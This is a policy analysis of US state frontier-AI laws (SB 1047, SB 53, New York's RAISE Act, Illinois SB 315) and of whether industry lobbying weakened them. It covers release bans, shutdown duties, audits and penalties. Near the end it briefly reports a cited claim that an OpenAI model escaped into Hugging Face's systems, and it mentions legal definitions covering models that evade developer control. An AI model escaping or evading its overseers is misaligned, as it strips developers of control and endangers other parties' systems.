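| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027, "in detail" | From 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release, with machine-readable risk summaries |
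| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Alert if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
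| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement with owners | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### One developer, three models

The three models from the first section's example show how the duties add up. Suppose the company that trains them earned $2 billion in 2027, operates in the EU and all three states, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It trains and releases all three models in 2028, and before then it had never trained a model above 10^25 operations.

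In February, training reaches 3 × 10^25 operations. In Europe, the company must notify the Commission and prepare the documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content. It must also evaluate and secure the model, mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. As a signatory of the Code, it writes a safety framework, tests the model during training and sends the AI Office a Model Report. The three states' frontier laws require nothing yet.

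*June: 3 × 10^26 operations.* In Europe, the company repeats the notification, the evaluation and the Model Report for the new model and updates its framework where necessary. The state duties begin when it starts training:

- California requires a published framework, notices to staff about their whistleblower rights and an anonymous internal channel. It also requires a transparency report at release, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days.
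- New York requires the framework, the transparency report and the summaries as well, but incident reports are due within 72 hours. The company must also file its disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs before it develops the model in the state.
- Illinois requires everything that New York does, along with whistleblower protections like California's. The duty to hire an auditor every year begins 90 days after the company first qualifies.

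One framework and one transparency report could probably satisfy all three states, if the company writes them to the strictest version of each requirement.

In November, the company trains a new model using 3 × 10^27 operations. It sends the Commission another notification and the AI Office another Model Report, and publishes another transparency report for the states. Its existing framework, disclosure statements, quarterly summaries and yearly audit now cover the new model too. None of the four laws requires the company to justify the tenfold increase or to wait before making it.

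The duties depend on whether a model passes a threshold, what the company earned the year before, how many models it releases, how much time passes and whether an incident occurs. They also depend on the company's own risk assessments, since a model that crosses one of the company's danger thresholds may need safeguards that take months to build. None of the duties depends on the ratio between one model and the next, which is ten in this case.

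The penalties would not delay the company for long either. If it released the November model in breach of its own framework, a first violation could cost it $1 million in each of the three states. The $3 million total is 0.15 percent of its 2027 revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of revenue, would be $60 million.

Duties owed on a fixed schedule even fall more heavily, per model, on a slow developer. If the company had left ten years between its second and third models, it would have owed each state up to 40 quarterly summaries in that time and undergone about ten Illinois audits. With five months between them, it owes each state one or two summaries and undergoes at most one audit.

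## Prohibitions that were drafted and then vetoed or removed

All three state laws are milder than bills that came before them. The spring 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have barred companies from starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Later versions would have barred them from using or releasing such a model, and the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar clause. These prohibitions were all conditional, and no version of either bill limited pace.

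### The bar on starting to train

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. A note published the following week by the law firm Benesch, *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), described it as a bill about due diligence and testing before a model's release, and mentioned the bill's "kill switch" in the headline.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the bill's 20 March version, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform as well as those. Before training one, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a *hazardous capability*. A hazardous capability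 was the ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from crimes that a model committed autonomously, and threats of similar severity. The developer would also have had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes that others might make to the model after training.

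A developer that could make this determination had to certify it to the state under penalty of perjury. Other developers could still train a model, but they first had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, follow official guidance and write a safety protocol. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite these measures, they had to "refrain from initiating training". The bill applied the same test before release.

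Amendments on 16 April made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". Under the April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer could qualify most easily if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general capability, than a model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that was already exempt. A company catching up with last year's models might have used this route, but a company building the world's most capable model could not. SB 1047 therefore placed heavier duties and a risk test on companies that advanced capabilities, but it did not cap how capable their models could be.

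The April bill also came close to creating a power to order a halt. It would have let a court order a developer to shut down a model or delete its weights if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A new office, the Frontier Model Division, would have written guidance on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. The division would also have reviewed developers' yearly certificates, issued safety standards and advised the Attorney General, but it would have had no power to approve or refuse a training run.

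The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bar on training appears in both the April and 5 June texts, so the version the Senate passed almost certainly included it.

### The rewrite in June 2024

The bill's first committee in the other chamber, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, removed the bar on training. Its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) prints the bill with the committee's proposed changes, which replaced the duty to refrain from training with a duty to take "other reasonable measures" against unreasonable risks. The changes also abolished the limited duty exemption, partly because it relied on developers assessing a model before it existed. The committee gave no separate reason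 for striking the bar on training, although the same difficulty applied to it.

The committee made the rule on release stricter. The bill had only required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. After checking a dictionary, the committee concluded that this arguably meant only that they had to try their best, so it substituted a flat prohibition. From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model.

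That certificate was the closest thing to a licence in SB 1047, because a developer could not have released its model without it. But the auditor would have certified compliance with the bill's requirements, so a developer that met them would have had a strong claim to a certificate, however large its model.

In its analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and called for a government moratorium if they would not. The letter quotes an OpenAI statement that leading developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The committee cited the letter as evidence of the danger but did not adopt its remedy. Defending the bill against critics,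 it wrote that SB 1047 puts no ban on AI "above a certain compute threshold" and creates no licensing regime. At least in this committee, the absence of a cap was deliberate, since the bill's defenders presented it as a point in the bill's favour.

### The August amendments and the final text

By July, the prohibition covered commercial and public use. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the bill did not address private use, which left companies with in-house models unsure whether the prohibition applied to them.

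Further amendments followed in August, after months of objections from developers and trade associations. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main ones:

- They abolished the Frontier Model Division and moved some of its functions to the state's Government Operations Agency.
- They removed criminal penalties for perjury, leaving civil penalties for false statements.
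- They replaced the standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

The change of standard matters most to a company that does everything a careful developer would and still cannot be confident that its model is safe. Such a company would have struggled to give reasonable assurance but could plausibly show reasonable care. With no division to receive developers' safety protocols, the amended bill also required companies to publish them, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

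The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final text sent to the governor, still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from using such a model except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and large fine-tuned versions of them.

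This wording closed the gap that Foley & Lardner had found. A company that kept a dangerous model internal and used it to write code for the next model would apparently have broken the law, because that work is neither training nor evaluation of the dangerous model. No enacted state law contains a rule like this, though California's SB 53 requires such a company to provide a summary of the risks.

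| Version of SB 1047 | Before training | Before use or release | Audits | State body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safety determination, or safeguards and no training if an unreasonable risk remained | Duty to refrain if an unreasonable risk remained | As appropriate | Frontier Model Division |
| April 2024 | As in March, with the determination optional | As in March | As appropriate | Frontier Model Division |
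| June 2024, with the committee's changes | Safeguards, shutdown capability and protocol | Prohibition on commercial or public use and release if the model "can" cause or enable critical harm | Certificate needed before use or release from 2028 | The division, under a new Board of Frontier Models |
| August 2024, enrolled | As in June, under a standard of reasonable care | Prohibition, now including internal use, if the model "will" cause or materially enable critical harm | Every year from 2026, with no certificate needed | Board of Frontier Models and Government Operations Agency |

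The shutdown requirement stayed in the bill throughout. The enrolled version required a developer to be able to stop training a model and to stop running every copy it controlled. The developer also had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, which it chose itself.

SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability too, to identify any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep records for seven years. The rule applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. A state would need records like these to enforce a compute cap. SB 1047 would have required the records without setting a cap, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

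The enrolled bill based its penalties on the market price of the computing power used to train the model. The maximum was 10 percent of that price for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power, a first violation could cost up to $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the Attorney General could seek an injunction against any violation, so a court might have blocked a dangerous release before anyone was hurt.

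### Newsom's reasons and the text of the bill

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, the Senate approved the final text the next day, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He gave his reasons in a letter to the Senate.

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He was right about the bill's coverage. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the law. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.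 His objection to the threshold therefore cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. That is accurate too, since the bill's duties depended on the model rather than where people used it. But the dangers the bill addressed do not depend much on the setting. A model that can give precise instructions for attacking a power grid is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant.

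He also claimed that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. That is true of the paperwork, tests and audit, which the bill would have required of a large model's developer even if customers used the model only to summarize emails. But the prohibition was much narrower. It applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm.

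In his veto message, Newsom called for rules that can adapt and for a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The enrolled bill partly provided for both. It required the agency to update the compute threshold every year, taking into account the computing used for models already identified as dangerous, and to issue yearly guidance consistent with that of the federal AI Safety Institute, whose evidence-based work Newsom praised. His criticism applies more strongly to the initial threshold. The Assembly committee said in June that it was roughly ten times the computing power used for any existing model, so legislators were regulating models that nobody had yet been able to test.

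His last concern was that the bill might curtail innovation. That is a forecast, and the text cannot settle it.

Newsom's letter vetoing SB 1047 did not mention the bill's ban on dangerous releases. He summarized the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" and creating a state board. The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the safeguards and policies mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. SB 53 later required something close to this. Newsom also did not accuse the bill of capping AI development. He wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", which treats the speed of AI as something regulators should match. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the argument that the state had no role in national security risks. The letter therefore does not show whether he would have signed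 a release ban with a different threshold.

### The audit duty cut from SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law without a ban on dangerous releases or a required shutdown capability. The legislators who considered it still worried about catastrophe. In July 2025, the same committee's *CalCompute* (2025) warned that a frontier model could "design the next pandemic".

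California's plans for audits also weakened in stages. The committee's version of SB 1047 would have required developers to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model, starting in 2028. The enrolled version moved the start of audits up to 2026 but let developers release a model without waiting for one. SB 53 at first postponed audits to 2030, and late amendments to the bill then removed them.

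Of these proposals, only the 2028 certificate could have delayed a particular model. The duty cut from SB 53 would have helped check whether companies met a safety minimum, and removing it made broken promises harder to detect. The duty would not have affected how fast a company could build larger models.

### New York's release ban

New York came closer than California to keeping a conditional prohibition. Under the RAISE Act of June 2025, a large developer could not deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, describes critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something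 that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

The ban applied to deployment and not to training. It resembled SB 1047's final prohibition, without the earlier bar on starting a training run.

Governor Hochul signed the act on condition that the legislature amend it. New York's governors often do this, and the follow-up laws are called chapter amendments. The prohibition was on the statute book for 98 days before the chapter amendment replaced the act's text with one based on SB 53. Hochul did not have to veto the act, but New York, like California, ended up without the prohibition.

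The replacement text defines disaster more broadly than the text it replaced. The threshold is now harm to more than 50 people instead of 100 or more, and the definition also covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developers' control. But the definition now determines only what developers must assess, describe and report.

A company's own tests might find that its new model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and that users could easily get around the safeguards. Under the June 2025 text, the company could not deploy the model in New York if the risk was unreasonable, whatever its own safety plan said. Under the current text, releasing the model is illegal if the plan promises to withhold such a model, but legal if the plan permits release after a warning to users and the company publishes an honest summary of what it found.

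### A fast developer that passes the test

Restoring all these prohibitions would still leave the pace of development unregulated. Suppose SB 1047 had become law as enrolled, and a company trained three models in 2026, using 2 × 10^26 operations in January, 2 × 10^27 in June and 2 × 10^28 in December. Before each training run, the company had a safety protocol and a working shutdown capability. It tested each model, added appropriate safeguards and found no unreasonable risk. It sent the Attorney General a signed statement within 30 days of first using each model, and it passed its yearly audit. SB 1047 would have allowed all three training runs, although the last used 100 times as many operations as the first.

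The company has complied with the whole bill while increasing its training compute a hundredfold in less than a year. Nobody could have required it to wait between models, but the bill did require the company's protocol to explain how its tests addressed the risk that one model might help create another capable of critical harm. If that explanation was good enough, the company could use each model to build the next.

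A cautious rival might spend three years on a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If tests showed that the model gave detailed help with biological weapons and that no safeguard worked reliably, the bill would have barred the rival from using or releasing it. The slower company would have had to stop while the faster one continued, because the bill restricted models for being dangerous and did not limit how quickly companies developed them.

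The result is the same under the March 2024 version, as long as the fast company also passes the test before each training run. It is also the same under New York's June 2025 text, which applied its risk test only at deployment.

### The argument that nobody could have passed

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that a test no developer can pass amounts to a ban. The California Chamber of Commerce made this argument about the June 2024 text, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at length. The chamber wrote that a developer had to determine before training that its model was safe enough for the exemption, but could find that out only by training the model. It called this "a perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether.

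The chamber misread the exemption, because a developer that could not claim it could still train after taking on the full set of duties. The objection is stronger against the separate bar on training, which the quoted passage does not mention. Before a training run, a company would have had to decide whether an unreasonable risk would remain in a model whose abilities nobody could yet measure. It would also have had to sign certificates of compliance under penalty of perjury. Cautious lawyers might well have advised against any run much larger than the last. If every leading company had received that advice, the clause would have worked as a cap on the size of training runs.

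The argument extends to the release ban as well as the bar on training. In the committee's June version, the release ban applied if a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. A very capable model probably can in some circumstances, so the ban's reach would have depended on how strictly a court read the word "unreasonable".

The prohibition would have been hardest to comply with for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These developers would have remained responsible for copies that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of such copies. It noted that a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, while GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion, or 65 million times as many, according to leaked figures. If a modest amount of fine-tuning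 could remove a dangerous model's safeguards, its developer might never have been able to publish the weights lawfully. The prohibition could therefore have limited the capability of the models that companies could release openly, although they could still have offered more capable models through their own servers.

The enrolled bill gives this reading much less support. It no longer barred training, and the test for its release ban was whether a model "will cause or materially enable" critical harm. Harm done with other software no longer counted unless the model had materially contributed to that software's ability to cause it. Each developer would have applied the test to its own model first, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the developer was wrong. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court could have compared its safety protocol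 with those of similar companies. To stop the whole industry under this test, the state would in practice have had to show that even the most careful developer's model was unreasonably dangerous.

If the state had managed that, the effect would have resembled a moratorium. Companies could still have trained and tested new models, but few could have kept paying for larger ones without being able to sell them or use them internally. The halt would have lasted until a developer found safeguards good enough to pass, and that developer could then have moved as fast as it liked.

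## The case that industry lobbying decided the outcome

California's governor vetoed a bill that would have banned dangerous releases, and New York's ban was removed when its bill was rewritten. AI companies and investors had campaigned for weaker rules in both states, and some of the politicians behind the laws blame that kind of pressure. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act with Assembly Member Alex Bores, accused the industry of "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July 2026, he said Congress had not acted because many of its members are "captive to special interests", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

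### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of voters

The argument starts from a difference in stakes. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each a year and would be worth $50 a year to each of California's 39 million residents. The benefits would be nearly $2 billion a year and the costs $1 billion, so the state should adopt the rule. But a company with $200 million at stake will hire lobbyists and send executives to hearings, while a resident with $50 at stake won't take a day off work to testify. Legislators therefore hear mainly from the five companies.

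The imbalance is worse for catastrophic risks. The public gains a lower chance of a disaster that may never happen, and people who escape a disaster rarely know that a law protected them.

Lobbying is also cheap compared with what the bills could cost companies. Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, its highest annual total since it began in 2010, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). SB 1047 would have allowed a $100 million penalty for a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, so a year of lobbying on that scale would pay for itself if it cut the chance of one such penalty by five percentage points.

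The public did have some organised advocates. Fortune (2024) reported that SB 1047's supporters included Encode Justice, a youth group, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill, and the group's vice president, Sunny Gandhi, told The Markup that companies feared it because "liability is alien to tech" (*Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024).

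### The letters on SB 1047

On 8 May 2024, a coalition that included business associations opposed SB 1047 in a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association. The letter described the bill by its most demanding duty, the safety determination before training. The Senate passed the bill anyway, but in June an Assembly committee removed that determination and the bar on training. Business groups and the committee both objected that developers could not assess a model before it existed, so the deletion doesn't show whether the committee gave in to pressure or found the argument convincing.

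In June, Meta wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to complain of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic duties on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, so it had more reason than most rivals to fear being held responsible for modified copies. Smaller organizations shared the worry. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener in August that they supported safe development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community.

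Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, according to The Markup, although ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders claimed that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech" and that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed the claim about jail because the criminal penalty covered lying to the state about a model's design or testing.

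The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, sent the most detailed objections. It argued that the $100 million cost threshold would soon catch start-ups, that officers would have to swear to risks nobody could measure, and that the shutdown duty was excessive. It also objected to regulating developers before they sell anything, writing that American companies had succeeded because they could research and publish "largely unfettered by regulation" until their products reached the public.

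OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter on 21 August, six days after the main amendments. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risks concern national security and a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China. It also warned that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was largely right, since OpenAI objected to state enforcement but did not ask for changes to any duty.

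Anthropic's requests are the easiest to check against the outcome, because the company listed them. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made all its proposed changes. It wanted the state to stop prescribing what safety plans contain and to hold companies liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as enacted in 2025 |
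|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but another agency took some of its powers | No such division |
| Before any harm, penalise only missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly granted, but the Attorney General could still seek injunctions | Largely granted |
| Remove criminal penalties | Granted | None |
| Publish redacted safety plans instead of filing them with the state | Granted | Granted |
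| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Refused | Granted |
| Drop the customer checks for cloud providers | Refused | No such checks |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count in court after a catastrophe | Granted | No such clause |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about "halfway" between the company's own proposal and the original. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it wasn't certain.

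The table supports the lobbying explanation. SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic, one of the largest developers, had asked for a year earlier, down to the number of days. But Anthropic also wanted companies to face liability for bad plans, and SB 53 left that out. Anthropic also didn't ask legislators to remove a limit on pace, because the bill had none.

Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but he did not accept the company's main argument, since he rejected the idea that California had no role in national security risks. Some opponents, such as Representative Zoe Lofgren, had no AI company to protect. In a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she warned that companies might leave California or withhold models there. The companies may have persuaded her, but she may also have been defending her region's economy.

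### What the companies spent

The best-known spending figure covers much more than SB 1047. Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, the quarter in which SB 1047 passed and Newsom vetoed it, up from an average of about $261,000 in the previous two quarters. But CalMatters (2024) found that Google sent $7 million to one trade association and $2.75 million to another, and both ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies fund journalism. That left about $950,000 for everything else, and Google's filing listed more than 30 bills. Wiener himself said Google's lobbying on SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online.

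OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024, according to KQED. The company spent nearly $140,000 on lobbying there that year and just over $155,000 in 2025. Anthropic reported more than $200,000 in 2025, its first year of such spending. These are small sums for companies of their size. In Washington, OpenAI's lobbying spending fell from $460,000 to $430,000 in the quarter of the veto, and Andreessen Horowitz's fell from $660,000 to $450,000, according to Axios (2024).

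The larger sums came in 2025, when AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into California politics, according to CalMatters. That total includes campaign contributions, lobbying and gifts to non-profits at politicians' request. Nearly $30 million came from Meta, which put $20 million into a committee to elect candidates who favor fewer AI rules. Google made a $10,000 gift at Wiener's request in June 2025, while he was carrying SB 53. In Washington, lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

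Lobbying totals cannot show which clauses the spending affected, because companies don't have to break down their spending by bill. A letter from a major employer also adds almost nothing to the totals, whatever its influence. They do show that spending grew after the first and strictest bill failed.

### SB 53 and its missing audit

The audit duty in SB 53 is a cleaner test because legislators added it and then removed it. An Assembly committee added it in July 2025 and approved the bill 9 to 0 despite renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Legislators had removed it by September. The final bill also cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the duty to report stolen code when nobody was physically hurt, as San Francisco Public Press reported.

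It is unclear who asked for the audit to be removed. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff said they couldn't answer.

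Anthropic is unlikely to have asked California to drop the audits. In its August 2024 letter, the company named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable, and it later supported Illinois's bill, which included audits. TechNet is more likely to have asked, because it opposed the audits in Illinois, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amended text appeared. KQED (2025) described it as the first major AI company to do so. Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. OpenAI did not endorse it. In an August letter to Newsom that did not name the bill, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition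 of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 53 contains no such general exemption.

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 too, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Newsom signed it anyway. The law was weaker than the version the committee approved in July, but the industry's main trade groups had wanted no law at all.

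### The pressure before Hochul's redraft

The link between what companies requested and what they got is closest in New York. After SB 53 became law, AI companies and start-ups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to make the RAISE Act resemble it, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. In December 2025, she proposed replacing the bill's text with that of SB 53, almost word for word. Her version removed the release ban and a duty to adopt safety standards that would reasonably reduce the risk of harm.

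In the same week, a super PAC called Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores, a candidate for Congress, which claimed that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs". Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs supporting politicians friendly to the AI industry, according to a New York Times report cited in *California's newly signed AI law*.

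Bores had already got his bill through the legislature, so advertisements against him could not change the text that Hochul was considering. Other legislators could take them as a warning that sponsoring a strict AI bill might hurt them politically. Bores himself did not give up, and he and Gounardes got the 72-hour reporting deadline restored and secured a new office to oversee the law.

Two details complicate the claim that lobbying decided the outcome. The act's audit and whistleblower sections had been removed before the legislature passed it, and Bores said, according to MultiState, that New York's labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section. Hochul's version dropped clauses that would have covered foreign developers such as DeepSeek. American companies had little reason to want a Chinese rival exempted, so this change is easier to explain if Hochul adopted California's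 text as a whole than if lobbyists chose each deletion.

Hochul may have done so because the companies asked, or because she wanted the two states' laws to match. The companies had made the second reason possible by accepting California's SB 53 as a standard. Bores said some in the industry were treating that law as a ceiling.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reported, based on European Commission documents, that OpenAI had argued to officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently "high-risk", a category that carries heavy duties under the AI Act. OpenAI largely got what it wanted in the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, which did not put all such systems in that category and gave their developers a separate, shorter list of duties at that stage.

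OpenAI's request concerned which duties would apply to its models. It did not need to lobby against a cap on their size, because the Act had never contained one. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two European developers, later resisted duties on the largest models with their governments' help, but the enacted Act still imposes them.

### Laws that passed over objections

Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law from 2026, shows that trade groups can lose. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, opposed the bill at a hearing in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont in May to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry also failed to stop the U.S. Senate from removing a ten-year ban on state AI laws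 from a budget bill in July 2025, by a vote of 99 to 1.

Illinois is the more relevant case, because its SB 315 covers frontier developers. TechNet told a committee in May 2026 that the bill's audits would force private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. But TechNet disagreed with two of the most important frontier developers. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Vows to Sign AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and that OpenAI said the three state laws were beginning to create a national framework.

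A defender of the lobbying explanation can answer that the companies supported Illinois's law because they had already won. By 2026 they were choosing between disclosure rules that they largely followed and a patchwork of stricter ones. Common rules may also help large companies, since a start-up has fewer lawyers to do the work. Andreessen Horowitz said SB 1047's certificates would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech".

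The answer is plausible, but it makes the lobbying explanation hard to disprove. If opposing a law and supporting it both count as signs of industry control, no company's position could be evidence against the explanation. A fairer test is whether a law contains something the companies opposed and could have done without. New York's 72-hour deadline meets this test, because Anthropic had asked for 15 days in 2024 and SB 53 had allowed 15 days. Illinois's audit requirement meets it for TechNet but not for Anthropic.

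The largest developers have also kept changing their positions. According to the blogger Goryachev (2026), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53 by having developers monitor models during training and evaluation. OpenAI cited its own model's escape into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forkast describes OpenAI's support for state rules as an attempt to make California's the national standard, so the request may be partly strategic. Some company leaders have since called for a slower pace.

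### Caps that nobody drafted

Earlier drafts included the release bans, the audits and the higher fines. Companies or trade groups opposed at least some of these, so lobbying may explain why they disappeared. None of the drafts capped compute. In their letters, the companies objected to the new state agency, criminal penalties, a short reporting deadline and enforcement before any harm had occurred. When OpenAI complained about the pace of innovation, it was objecting to a side effect of safety rules.

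Supporters of the lobbying explanation reply that the industry can also influence legislators before anyone writes a bill. A legislator who expects a hard fight may never propose the measure, leaving no letter or amendment to show the industry's influence. Catherine Bracy, founder of the non-profit TechEquity, told CalMatters that the companies' political funds have "a chilling effect" even on legislators nobody has yet spent money against.

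Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which is influence over what officials consider, and thirteen named advocacy. The interviews record what informed people believe about the channels of influence, so they cannot establish that any particular proposal would have existed without that influence.

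The timing of SB 1047 counts against the reply. Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, before OpenAI had a lobbyist in Sacramento and more than a year before the large super PAC pledges. He had consulted people in the technology industry the previous autumn, so companies could have influenced the first draft. But he proposed a bar on training, a shutdown duty and heavy fines, which a senator avoiding a fight with the industry would hardly have done. He may have judged that a cap would lose even the votes he had, but nothing he has said publicly shows that he considered one.

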